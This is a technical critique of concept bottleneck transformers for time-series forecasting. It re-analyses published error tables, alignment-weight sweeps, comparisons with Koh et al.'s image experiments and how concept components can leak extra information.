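The fairest comparison in the manuscript is with an Autoformer of similar size that has no bottleneck and no alignment loss. The appendix to *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* gives the mean squared error of each network and its standard deviation over the five seeds. Without a free component, the results are:

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Change | Attention bottleneck | Change |
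|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.202 ± 0.006 | 0.206 ± 0.009 | +2.0% | 0.224 ± 0.006 | +10.9% |
| Traffic | 0.613 ± 0.018 | 0.627 ± 0.031 | +2.3% | 0.629 ± 0.023 | +2.6% |
| Weather | 0.257 ± 0.004 | 0.260 ± 0.015 | +1.2% | 0.281 ± 0.025 | +9.3% |
| Illness | 3.585 ± 0.331 | 3.721 ± 0.268 | +3.8% | 3.966 ± 0.296 | +10.6% |
| Exchange rate | 0.152 ± 0.006 | 0.158 ± 0.009 | +3.9% | 0.208 ± 0.026 | +36.8% |
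| ETT | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.174 ± 0.010 | +5.5% | 0.178 ± 0.011 | +7.9% |

The percentages are calculated from the rounded averages and do not appear in the appendix. Rounding matters for the smallest ones, since the weather gap of 0.003 could be anything from 0.002 to 0.004.

For the feed-forward bottleneck, all six gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across the bottleneck's five runs. On electricity, for example, the gap is 0.004 and the standard deviation is 0.009. No single result therefore shows that the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

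Squared error rises on all six datasets, by an average of 3.1%. If the bottleneck made no difference and the error on each dataset were independently as likely to rise as to fall, it would rise on all six only once in 64 times. The mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors without squaring them, also rises on all six, by 0.3% to 3.7%, but this is weak confirmation because both measures come from the same forecasts. A small real loss of accuracy is therefore more likely than none, although six datasets are too few to estimate its size precisely.

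Five seeds are too few to settle the question on a single dataset. Given the spread in the electricity runs, detecting a true gap of 0.004 four times out of five at the 5% significance level would take about 57 runs of each network. At half an hour per run, those 114 runs would take about 57 hours on one card. Detecting a gap of 5% would take only about nine runs of each.

The attention bottleneck increases forecasting error more clearly than the feed-forward bottleneck does. On electricity and exchange rates, the increase is more than four times the standard error of the difference. The median increase over the six datasets is 10% for the attention bottleneck and 3% for the feed-forward one, so where the bottleneck sits matters more here than whether there is one.

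One plausible reason is that attention mixes time steps, so without the residual connection the layer has no direct way to pass on information about a single step. A feed-forward block can let that information through. Exchange rates fit this explanation, since they have by far the largest loss and the latest rate is usually the best guide to the next one. But no experiment in the manuscript tests this explanation.

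All these gaps also include the effect of removing the residual connection, so the attention bottleneck might lose 10% even with α = 0.

### Adding a free component

If the loss comes from a lack of room in the bottleneck, a free component should reduce it. The appendix has a second set of results for networks with a free component, each compared with a newly trained control:

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Change | Attention bottleneck | Change |
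|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.280 ± 0.165 | 0.207 ± 0.005 | −26.1% | 0.231 ± 0.009 | −17.5% |
| Traffic | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.393 ± 0.013 | −36.5% | 0.642 ± 0.022 | +3.7% |
| Weather | 0.269 ± 0.000 | 0.271 ± 0.016 | +0.7% | 0.290 ± 0.027 | +7.8% |
| Illness | 3.405 ± 0.208 | 3.661 ± 0.237 | +7.5% | 3.586 ± 0.241 | +5.3% |
| Exchange rate | 0.152 ± 0.003 | 0.155 ± 0.010 | +2.0% | 0.195 ± 0.029 | +28.3% |
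| ETT | 0.155 ± 0.004 | 0.174 ± 0.006 | +12.3% | 0.177 ± 0.003 | +14.2% |

At first sight the bottleneck improves electricity and traffic forecasts enormously. Neither improvement holds up.

The electricity control has an average error of 0.280 with a standard deviation of 0.165, compared with 0.202 ± 0.006 for the control in the other table. A single failed run would explain the higher average and larger spread, since four runs with an error of 0.206 and one with 0.575 give the reported average and standard deviation. The same calculation for the mean absolute error gives 0.318 for the four ordinary runs, which matches the average in the other table. Compared with an ordinary run of about 0.206, the feed-forward bottleneck's 0.207 differs by less than 1%, and the attention bottleneck's 0.231 is about 12% worse instead of 17.5% better.

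The traffic result looks like a copying error. The feed-forward bottleneck's squared error, 0.393 ± 0.013, is identical to the attention bottleneck's absolute error in the cell to its left. Without a free component, the same kind of network scored 0.627.

The absolute error of the same runs is another reason for doubt. In every other Autoformer traffic result, the square root of the squared error is 2.01 to 2.07 times the absolute error, but here it is only 1.66 times. If the absolute error of 0.377 is right and the usual ratio holds, the squared error should be about 0.57 to 0.61. The bottleneck may then still have done slightly better than the control's 0.619, but by 2% to 7% rather than 36.5%.

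A third oddity is that the weather control has a standard deviation of 0.000 for both kinds of error. Five separately seeded networks rarely produce errors that match to three decimal places, and the weather control in the other table varied by 0.004. Perhaps the five runs shared a seed, or the numbers come from a single run.

The ETT result does not have this problem and is the strongest evidence that the feed-forward bottleneck reduces accuracy. The gap of 0.019 is almost six times its standard error. The bottleneck scored 0.174 both with and without a free component, while the control improved from 0.165 to 0.155 with one. The two controls probably differ because the number of attention heads depends on the number of components, so the networks in this table have three heads per layer where the others would have two.

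The free component made little difference. Leaving out the doubtful traffic value, the feed-forward bottleneck did slightly better with the free component on illness and exchange rates, slightly worse on electricity and weather, and the same on ETT. The attention bottleneck did better on three datasets and worse on three. A lack of room for extra information was therefore probably not the main cause of the accuracy loss, although adding the free component may have made each of the others narrower.

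The errors in both tables match those in the 2024 version of the work, down to the standard deviations, but the similarity scores differ. The hour-of-day component of the feed-forward bottleneck scores much higher in the 2026 version. Either the team changed how they measured similarity, or the new scores come from different networks than the errors do. In the second case, the tables would not give the accuracy of the networks that the manuscript shows to be readable.

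A revision may still fix these problems. The Neurosymbolic AI Journal lists the manuscript as "Major Revision", meaning the editors want substantial changes before they accept it.

### Is performance "largely unaffected"?

That is how van Sprang and colleagues summarise the results in their abstract. In the conclusions they drop the qualifier and write that performance "remains unaffected". In the 2024 version they described the same numbers more carefully, saying that networks with a bottleneck typically did slightly worse, by an amount that varied with the dataset.

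The 2026 summary relies on a comparison with the scores that Wu's team published for the original Autoformer. A bottleneck network beats those scores on traffic, exchange rates and ETT, and comes within 5% on the other three datasets. Both statements are correct only if the better of the two bottlenecks counts for each dataset, a result that someone who has to choose one design in advance won't always get. On electricity, the feed-forward bottleneck is 3% worse than Wu's network and the attention bottleneck is 15% worse. On illness, the attention bottleneck stays within 5%, while the feed-forward bottleneck falls slightly outside that margin.

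Wu's network also has a different size, with two encoder layers instead of three. On ETT its error was 0.255, compared with 0.174 for the feed-forward bottleneck and 0.155 for the team's own network without a bottleneck. The bottleneck network's error is 32% lower than Wu's, but that of the ordinary network in the same set-up is 39% lower. Exchange rates follow the same pattern, with 0.197 for Wu's network, 0.155 for the bottleneck and 0.152 for the ordinary network. The gain over Wu's network comes from the rest of the set-up, and the bottleneck reduces that gain. The win on traffic depends on the value that looks like a copying error.

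The manuscript also includes a test on artificial data, a sum of three sine waves with random noise. The team used an attention bottleneck with one head per wave and raised α to 0.8. They conclude that the network forecasts well, with a squared error of 0.36 ± 0.17. The noise has a variance of 0.04, so a perfect forecaster would score about 0.04, and always predicting the average would score about 0.70. If the team rescaled the series to a variance of 1, as is common, these scores become about 0.06 and 1. The network therefore achieved between half and two-thirds of the possible improvement over predicting the average, which is mediocre for three regular waves. The team compared different values of α but did not test an ordinary Autoformer, so the alignment loss may not be the cause of this result.

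Van Sprang and colleagues add that other transformers gave similar results. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework*, a November 2025 poster by Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, applied the method to a standard transformer, the Autoformer and the later forecasting transformer FEDformer. Its abstract describes performance as "mostly unaffected". The error tables in the 2026 appendix cover only the Autoformer, so readers can't check whether the small feed-forward loss and the larger attention loss also occur in the other models.

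"Largely unaffected" reasonably describes the feed-forward bottleneck on most of these datasets. A 3% rise in error is about the standard deviation between seeds on electricity, and the larger network changed the ETT result by more than ten times as much. The phrase does not fit the attention bottleneck or ETT with a free component, where both bottlenecks lose 12% or more.

### The linear model that beats the transformers

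The tables also give errors for the AR model on its own, and on most datasets they are lower than those of every transformer. The comparison here is with the ordinary network from the first results table:

| Dataset | AR model | Autoformer without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.497 | 0.202 |
| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.613 |
| Weather | 0.006 | 0.257 |
| Illness | 1.027 | 3.585 |
| Exchange rate | 0.082 | 0.152 |
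| ETT | 0.034 | 0.165 |

If these numbers are comparable, the trade-off between accuracy and readability hardly matters on five of the six datasets, because the AR model is already readable and would also be the most accurate choice. Van Sprang and colleagues call the result surprising. They point out that Zeng and colleagues found in 2022 that simple models sometimes beat forecasting transformers, but they leave that debate aside because they are studying how interpretable transformers are.

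The AR model's moderate win on exchange rates is plausible for a linear model, but its weather score is much harder to believe. Forecasting benchmarks usually rescale each series to a variance of about 1. On that scale, an error of 0.006 means that the model explains more than 99% of the variation in 21 weather measurements over the next 16 hours. A weighted sum of past values is unlikely to do that for measurements such as wind or rain.

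One possible explanation is that the AR scores are for the next step only. This would fit the results for weather and ETT, which have the shortest time steps, because little changes in 10 or 15 minutes. It doesn't fit the results for electricity, where the AR model does about two and a half times worse than the transformer. Predicting consumption one hour ahead should be much easier than predicting it over four days. The manuscript also plots AR forecasts that extend over many steps.

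It seems more likely that the AR scores cover one series from each dataset, while the transformer scores are averages over all the series. This would explain why the AR model is so good on weather and so poor on electricity, since a slow-moving measurement such as air pressure could have a tiny error and one erratic electricity customer could have a large one. Van Sprang and colleagues describe the AR model as fitted to the same training data as the transformer, but this does not establish how many of the series its scores include.

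The spread of the errors weakly supports this explanation. When a score pools easy and hard series, a few large errors raise the squared error more than the absolute error. For errors with a single normal distribution, the ratio of the square root of the squared error to the absolute error is 1.25. The AR model's ratio is close to 1.25 on weather, illness and exchange rates. The ordinary Autoformer's ratio is higher on all three, between 1.37 and 1.53, and on traffic it is 2.07, compared with 1.31 for the AR model. On ETT, however, the AR model's ratio is slightly higher.

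If the scores are comparable, the bottleneck network's result on ETT is hard to explain. The alignment loss trains one of the network's components to resemble the AR model, so the later layers would have access to something like a forecaster with an error of 0.034. Yet the network's error is 0.174, about five times as high. The component may resemble the AR model too loosely to be useful, or the decoder may be unable to turn its output into a forecast. The simpler explanation is that the two scores measure different things.

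The AR scores are therefore probably not a comparable baseline, and they don't show whether a readable model beats the Autoformer on these tasks. The missing experiment would take little compute. It would involve fitting the linear model to every series, forecasting the same number of steps and averaging the errors in the same way. If the linear model still had lower errors, making the transformer more readable would be of limited practical interest on these datasets, even without reducing its accuracy.

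### How much the forecasts depend on the bottleneck

Restricting one layer can only hurt the forecast to the extent that the forecast depends on that layer. The bottleneck is in the encoder, but the decoder also gets information from elsewhere. The Autoformer's encoder strips out the long-term trend, and the decoder builds the trend up separately. The decoder also receives the timestamps of the steps it has to forecast. For a series that mostly follows its trend, the forecast could be decent even if the bottleneck passed on very little information.

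The electricity network uses its bottleneck, because its forecasts change when the team edits the hour-of-day component. The manuscript has no comparable test for the other five datasets. It would be enough to replace the bottleneck layer's whole output with its average and measure how much the error rises. If the error barely changed, the small drops in accuracy in the tables would be weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making an important layer readable.

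The benchmarks may also be easy. If a network can get close to the best possible score by repeating daily and weekly patterns, a middle layer has little complicated information to carry and has room to represent the hour of day. This would also help explain why linear models do so well on such data. The same alignment loss could reduce accuracy more on a task that needs many interacting pieces of information in the same layer.

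### Other ways to build concepts into time-series models

Later systems use different restrictions, so their accuracy isn't quite comparable. Van Sprang and colleagues name two that extend their idea. In one, Forest, Wei and Fink (2025) have a network learn its own concepts by masking parts of the input. Their task is regression, predicting a quantity from a series instead of continuing the series. A network that learns its own concepts can learn ones that suit the task, so it should lose less accuracy than a network that has to match a concept somebody else chose, but a person has to work out afterwards what the learned concepts mean.

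Ma, Gao and Tran (2025) forecast using a small set of physically motivated concepts, which should suit some of the six datasets better than others. The oil temperature in an electricity transformer follows physical laws fairly closely, while exchange rates follow no comparable laws. A small loss of accuracy on data like transformer temperatures would therefore not be a reason to expect a small loss on data like exchange rates.

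An older system by Ferfoglia and colleagues (2024) detects anomalies. Its concepts are logical formulas that describe signals over time, such as "the pressure stays above this level for ten minutes", and it can translate these formulas into ordinary language. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) presents a more recent concept bottleneck in the same field and cites the 2025 poster.

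For any of these designs, the effect of the concept restriction is the difference in score from the same network without it, trained on the same data with several seeds. A comparison with other published forecasters would also reflect differences in size and training, as the comparison with Wu's scores does.

The choice of concepts also limits the electricity result. Grid operators may care more about temperature, public holidays or a factory's working hours than about the hour of day and a linear forecast. Some of these concepts need additional data, and the network may not be able to infer them from past consumption. Each must also keep its meaning over time. A component that represents temperature in January must still do so in July, when demand may rise with heat instead of cold. Van Sprang and colleagues leave such domain-specific concepts to future work, so their average loss of 3%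 applies to two concepts that the network can already compute from its input.

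## Experiments that vary only the weight

The bottleneck network in the benchmark tables has an extra loss and also lacks a residual connection, so the tables don't isolate the effect of the loss. Training a single design at several values of α changes only the weight of the loss. On electricity data, van Sprang's team found the same forecast error at α = 0 and α = 0.7, although the similarity to both concepts rose steeply. On an artificial series, the error fell as α rose. Older experiments by Koh's team suggest that the effect depends on the task, since concept training did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays but did reduce it on bird identification.

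### The electricity sweep

Van Sprang and colleagues ran this sweep in the 2024 version of their work, using the feed-forward bottleneck with a free component. The similarities below are CKA scores between each concept and the component assigned to it, computed on three batches of 32 test examples.

| α | λ | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Similarity to AR model | Similarity to hour of day |
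|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.199 ± 0.004 | 0.315 ± 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.207 ± 0.005 | 0.320 ± 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 ± 0.006 | 0.314 ± 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.199 ± 0.002 | 0.313 ± 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | none | 1.177 ± 0.027 | 0.876 ± 0.010 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The networks at α = 0 and α = 0.7 have the same squared error to three decimal places. Given the spread over five seeds, the true difference is probably less than 0.005 (2.5%) in either direction. The sweep therefore rules out a large loss of accuracy on this dataset, but not a loss of 1% or 2%.

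The error at α = 0.3 is 4% higher than at α = 0, probably because of noise. A gap that large between two given weights would arise by chance about one time in 40, but four weights make six pairs, so one such gap isn't very surprising. A bump in the middle isn't expected in theory either, because the training error of fully trained networks cannot fall as α grows. The bump does affect the benchmarks, because the team used α = 0.3 there. On the electricity data, that weight gave the worst forecasts of the four weights below 1 and much lower similarity than α = 0.5.

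Van Sprang and colleagues conclude cautiously that training for interpretability doesn't necessarily hurt performance in this set-up. The results support this better than their claim that α = 0.7 performed slightly best. Its squared error only ties with that of α = 0, and its lead in absolute error is 0.002, well within the spread between seeds.

Every network in the sweep lacks the residual connection, so the one at α = 0 also gives a rough idea of what removing it does. The ordinary Autoformer in the benchmark tables had an error of 0.202, or about 0.206 in the version with three heads if one run failed. An error of 0.199 without the connection means that removing it did no visible harm here. (The 2024 text at one point describes the similarity scores at α = 0 as those of a network "without bottleneck", while its appendix says that every run in the sweep had one. The 2026 manuscript gives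 separate scores for a network with no bottleneck, and they are different, so the appendix is probably right.)

Raising α from 0 to 0.3 lowered the alignment loss by about 0.39 and raised the test error by 0.008. The penalty could have increased the error much more. If the alignment loss fell by a similar amount on the training data, the training error could have risen by as much as 0.17, at 0.43 units of task loss per unit of alignment loss.

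### Similarity stops rising at about 0.5

By α = 0.5 the hour-of-day component scores 0.99, leaving almost no room to improve. The AR component levels off at just over 0.8. It scores only 0.81 even at α = 1, where the forecast no longer influences the network's parameters, so something else must limit it. The layers up to the bottleneck may be unable to reproduce the AR model, training may have ended too soon, or a better match on the training data may not carry over to the test data. Similarity scores on the training data would help to tell these explanations apart.

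At α = 1 the forecasting layers are untrained, so the error of 1.177 does not measure how much high alignment reduces accuracy. Always predicting the mean of a rescaled series gives a lower error, about 1.

A layer outside the bottleneck can have a high similarity score without being trained. In the same untrained network, the third encoder layer comes after the bottleneck, so at α = 1 it gets no training either. Its parts still score between 0.76 and 0.80 with the hour of day, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the network trained only to forecast. A random layer preserves much of the structure in its input, so it can look aligned when the layer before it is aligned.

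A fair test of the extreme case would first train the network on the concepts alone, then fix the result and train the remaining layers to predict from it. Koh's team trained some of their networks this way.

Van Sprang and colleagues tested no values of α between 0.7 and 1. Though narrow in α, this range covers every λ above 2.33, including 9 (α = 0.9) and 99 (α = 0.99). If one network can minimise both losses, the error should stay flat until α is very close to 1, but if the losses conflict mildly, it should start to climb somewhere in this range. Two or three more runs here would be a much stronger test than the existing runs of the claim that the losses agree.

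### The same weight on six datasets

The 2024 appendix also gives similarity scores for the other datasets, from networks with a free component. The team states that all its experiments used α = 0.3 unless it was varying the weight, and the resulting alignment differs enormously:

| Dataset | Attention: AR model | Attention: hour | Feed-forward: AR model | Feed-forward: hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
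| Electricity | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Traffic | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Illness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Exchange rate | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ETT | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Both concepts are clearly present only in the electricity and traffic datasets. In the illness and exchange rate datasets, neither component resembles its concept at all. The zeros for the hour are unavoidable if every timestamp in the data has the same hour, but the AR component also fails on four of the six datasets.

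On illness and exchange rates, learning readable concepts cannot explain a small rise in error, because the network did not learn them. On ETT, where the feed-forward bottleneck with a free component had 12% more error than the ordinary network, the network learned one concept moderately well and the other not at all. Alignment on traffic is excellent, but the squared error looks like a copying mistake. Electricity is the only dataset with both reasonably high similarity and a trustworthy error figure, so the sweep on it is a larger part of the evidence than the six-dataset table suggests.

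The AR component probably fails largely because of the Autoformer's design. On exchange rates, the attention heads in the first encoder layer score 0.85 for similarity to the AR model, although no loss trains them to match it. One layer later, in the bottleneck, the head that is trained to match it scores 0.06. On ETT, the score drops from about 0.57 to 0.00. Between these two points, the encoder subtracts a moving average, which removes the slowly changing level of the series. A linear forecast of an exchange rate consists mostly of that level. Raising the weight α could not restore information that an earlier step has removed, so moving the bottleneck to the first layer might help more.

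The 2026 manuscript gives higher scores for electricity, 0.80 for the AR model and 0.99 for the hour, without explaining the difference. It gives α = 0.3 for the experiments, but all 45 scores in its chart of the feed-forward network are identical to those in the 2024 version at α = 0.7, down to the standard deviations. The chart therefore almost certainly shows the α = 0.7 network, while the manuscript's error of 0.207 belongs to the network at α = 0.3. On electricity, the better-aligned network also forecasts slightly better, so the mismatch doesn't hide a loss of accuracy. For the other five datasets, no errors at α = 0.7 have been published, so we can't assume that the networks with the high scores have the errors in the benchmark table.

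The manuscript provides a better baseline for similarity, an Autoformer without a bottleneck. In that model, the parts of the second layer that correspond to the two concept components score 0.14 and 0.19. Those parts have no assigned roles, so a fairer comparison uses the highest-scoring part of the layer for each concept, which scores 0.39 for the AR model and 0.35 for the hour. At α = 0.7, the penalty roughly doubles the AR score and nearly triples the hour score.

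### Three sine waves

The artificial series in the 2026 manuscript is the sum of three parts:

$$f_1=\sin(2\pi t),\quad f_2=\tfrac12\sin\left(4\pi t+\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right),\quad f_3=\tfrac14\sin\left(6\pi t+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)+\varepsilon_t$$

The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each part is a concept with its own attention head in the bottleneck. Unlike the hour of day, these concepts together contain all the information useful for forecasting the series.

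Van Sprang and colleagues, who exclude α = 1, report that forecast error fell as the weight α rose, with slightly worse forecasts at weights below 0.8. They take this as a sign that well-chosen concepts improve performance, at least when the functions behind the data are known.

The spread between runs makes the trend uncertain. At α = 0.8, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.17, almost half the average error of 0.36. If errors at the other weights varied as much, the averages at two weights would have to differ by about 0.25 to be statistically significant in a standard test, and a slight change is well below that. A steady decline over several weights would be stronger evidence than a difference between any two, but five seeds per weight are too few when runs vary this much.

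That average is six to nine times the noise floor, depending on whether the team rescaled the series. A forecaster that reproduced only the largest wave would have an error of about 0.20 in the original units, or 0.28 after rescaling. The network did worse on average, even though one of its heads had a similarity of 0.93 with that wave. The later layers evidently did not fully use the information in the bottleneck, at least in the poorer runs.

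The heads for the second and third parts scored 0.97 and 0.37. The third score is low because noise makes up 56% of the third concept's variance. The concept's sine wave has an amplitude of ¼ and so a variance of (¼)²/2, or about 0.031, while the noise has a variance of 0.04. For a single number, CKA is the squared correlation, so a component that held only the clean wave could score at most 0.44. The head reached 84% of that maximum.

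A head could beat 0.44 only by also reproducing the noise, for example by subtracting the other two waves from the input. That would raise its similarity score without improving the forecast, because the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next. With the clean wave as the concept, the same head would have scored about 0.84, assuming the head behaves like a single number and contains no noise. So a low similarity score can come from a noisy target as well as from a network that failed to learn.

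Because the three concepts add up to the series, the two losses do not conflict, so any improvement at a higher α must come from easier training or better generalisation. Easier training seems more likely, since the penalty directly trains each head to extract a particular wave. Training the heads to match waves of the wrong frequencies would test this. If the error still fell, the benefit would come from any extra training signal in the middle of the network, and the choice of concepts would matter less than the manuscript suggests.

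### Knee X-rays and birds

Experiments on this trade-off started with Koh and colleagues, who compared four ways of training a network with one neuron per concept:

- *Standard* training uses only the task loss and ignores the concepts.
- *Joint* training minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses.
- *Sequential* training first teaches the network to predict the concepts, then trains the final part on those predictions.
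- *Independent* training also learns the concepts separately, but trains the final part on the true concept labels. At test time that part has to work with predicted concepts instead.

Standard training is the limit of joint training as λ goes to 0, and Koh and colleagues describe sequential training as the limit as λ goes to infinity.

The team used 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. The X-ray errors are root mean squared errors on grades from 0 to 3. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers. The ranges are two standard deviations over random seeds.

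| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Species error (%) | Bird attribute error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 | 17.5 ± 0.8 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 19.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 0.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 24.0 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |

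For the standard network, the concept errors come from linear readouts that the team fitted to its layers afterwards.

On X-rays, concept training lowered the error by about 5%, and the joint and sequential networks did equally well. On birds, the error rose from 17.5% to 19.9% with joint training and to 24.3% with sequential training. Koh and colleagues also plotted task error against concept error and found little trade-off on X-rays and some on birds, where joint networks with a low enough λ identified species more accurately.

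They searched over λ and reported the most accurate joint network that still predicted concepts well on validation data. This gave λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds. The two weights are closer when expressed as a weight α on the average concept loss, which is about 0.91 for X-rays, with 10 concepts, and 0.53 for birds.

For birds, switching from joint to sequential training raised the species error by 4.4 percentage points and did not improve the attribute predictions, which were slightly better on test images with joint training. In the simple example of two conflicting losses, the last small gain in alignment also increases the task loss far more than earlier gains of the same size.

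The difference between the tasks may come from the labels. Two X-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels, so the concept labels add information about each image beyond its grade. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade. The sequential network needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network trained on all of them, which suggests that the concepts improved generalisation. For birds, the team replaced the noisy attribute labels with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. The attribute labels then add no information about an individual photograph beyond its species label, although they do show the network which species resemble each other.

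Two further controls help to explain the loss of accuracy on birds. Removing the narrow layer from the standard network left the species error almost unchanged, at 17.3%. Adding a concept loss without forcing the answer through the concepts lowered the error to 16.2%. Accuracy fell only when the numbers that determine the answer also had to match the attributes, which supports the use of a free component.

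### What too small a weight does

The X-ray networks also provide a lower limit for the weight. Koh and colleagues trained a joint network with λ = 0.01, equivalent to an α of about 0.09 on the average concept loss. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true values, its grades became slightly less accurate. With the better-aligned networks, correcting just two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The network trained at the lower weight had learned its own version of the concepts, so its final part could not use the true values properly.

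In a sweep that records only task error, the smallest weight might look like the safest choice even if it gives the user concepts that cannot be corrected. In the electricity sweep, the team measured similarity at each α but did not report the clock-editing test at each one, so the smallest weight at which the edit works is unknown.

Even at a fixed weight, a network can respond better to corrections but be less accurate without them. On X-rays, the independent network did slightly worse than the joint and sequential ones before any corrections, but better when all ten concepts were set to their true values, because it had trained on true values. On birds, the team changed the inputs to the final part of one joint network from unbounded scores to probabilities between 0 and 1. Corrections then worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, an increase about as large as the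 one from joint concept training itself.

The ranking of the networks also depends on the test data. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of scene during training and shuffling the assignment at test time. The standard network's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint network and 49.6% for the sequential one. The joint network was therefore 14.5 points more accurate than the standard one, although it had been 2.4 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. The team calls this a toy experiment and doesn't expect every set of concepts to help. Still, a sweep on data that resembles the training set can overstate the loss of accuracy from concept training for a network that will face different data later.

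### A heavy weight on paper

Reported weights can be hard to interpret even when a paper uses a weighted average. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, added concept layers to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Their objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{concept loss}+\lambda\times\text{task loss}$$

Here λ multiplies the task loss, so their value of 0.2 means α = 0.8. The image part of their concept loss also sums the losses of all concepts instead of averaging them. By the formula, in one set-up with 15,000 concepts, the average concept loss counts 60,000 times as much as the task loss.

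Shi and colleagues kept CLIP's own layers fixed and trained only the concept layers and one scaling parameter, so the concept loss could not damage what CLIP had already learned. Most of the 15,000 concepts are also absent from any given image, and a network can quickly learn to make the loss on those concepts small. The ratio of the weights alone is therefore a poor guide to which loss dominates training.

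The main experiments all use λ = 0.2. They show that a network can be usefully accurate with a heavily weighted concept loss, but not whether a lighter weighting would have made it more accurate. When adapted to each dataset, the network was 3.9 points less accurate on average than a linear classifier on CLIP's features. Part of that gap may come from other restrictions, such as counting only the five strongest concepts towards each answer.

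### Flat, peaked and falling accuracy

The curves take three shapes, and each fits one of the cases in the theory of weighted sums:

| Experiment | What the representation has to match | Accuracy as the weight grows | Closest theoretical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hour of day and a linear forecast | Flat up to α = 0.7 | The losses agree |
| X-rays | Ten clinical findings | Slightly better, then flat | The losses agree, and the concepts improve generalisation |
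| Sine waves | The three parts of the series | Probably peaked, with the best result at a high α below 1 | The losses agree, and the concepts make training easier |
| Birds | 112 visible attributes | Falling | The losses conflict |

Only some of these targets, such as the hour of day, a bone spur and the colour of a wing, are concepts people ordinarily use to describe the world. The linear forecast is the output of another model that is simple enough to read. The sine waves are known only because the researchers generated the data from them, and real series rarely come with a list of their components. The sine-wave experiment, the only one in which accuracy seems to keep improving up to a high weight, is therefore the least like a practical application.

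A Pareto front that bulges outwards could also make the task loss flat. This doesn't fit the electricity curve, where similarity had already risen by α = 0.3 and was close to its limit at 0.5. It could apply to datasets such as illness, where similarity was near zero at α = 0.3 and nobody has published results for a higher weight.

The evidence for each shape is limited. The electricity curve has four usable points on one dataset, and the X-ray and bird results in the table have three each, with the middle one chosen for its good performance. Still, the differences among the four cases suggest when a network will lose accuracy. On X-rays and sine waves, the concepts contain most of the information that determines the answer. The electricity concepts contain less of it, but the free component can represent the rest. The bird network has neither advantage, because it has to separate 200 species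 using only 112 attributes and a single linear layer. Giving that network a free component and repeating the sweep would show whether its accuracy falls because it lacks one.

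## Tests of what the aligned representations contain

A network can keep its accuracy under an alignment loss in two ways. It can solve its task using the concepts it was trained to represent, or its concept components can also carry other useful information. The forecast error may be the same in both cases, but in the second, someone who assumes the hour-of-day component represents only the hour misunderstands how the network makes its forecast. A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the concepts alone, unless someone has also checked what the components contain.

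In the electricity results, the feed-forward bottleneck forecast almost as well as an ordinary network, even without a free component to carry information beyond the two concepts. Perhaps the decoder gets what it needs by other routes, but the concept components may also have been passing on more than their concepts, which is a reason to check what they contain.

### A second signal behind a score of 0.99995

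Suppose a component has two numbers, c and 0.1z. The first is the concept and the second is a scaled-down copy of an unrelated quantity. Both c and z have a variance of 1, and they are independent. The covariance between the component and the concept is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, and the component's own variances are 1 and 0.01. Linear CKA is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.01^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.0001}}\approx 0.99995$$

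The next layer can multiply the second number by ten and recover z exactly.

The score barely moves because CKA squares the variances. If the component carries z at scale s, the scaled z has variance s², and the alignment loss rises by only about s⁴/2. In the electricity objective, which averages over two concepts, carrying z at scale 0.1 raises the alignment loss by 0.000025. At α = 0.3, carrying z therefore lowers the overall objective if it reduces the squared forecast error by more than about 0.00001, or 0.005% of the error.

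A hundred unrelated numbers at this scale would together have as much variance as the concept, and the score would still be 0.995.

A higher weight doesn't prevent the leak. At α = 0.99, the same leak has to lower the forecast error by about 0.0025, or roughly 1%, to offset its penalty. But halving the scale of z cuts the penalty to a sixteenth, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its multiplier. This has practical limits, since large multipliers can be slow to learn and amplify any noise in the layer. The example shows that the loss permits such leaks, but measurements are needed to find out whether training produces them.

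### Leakage in trained networks

The first evidence came from concept bottleneck models for images. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a prediction. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they found that a network can predict a concept accurately while also relying on features unrelated to it.

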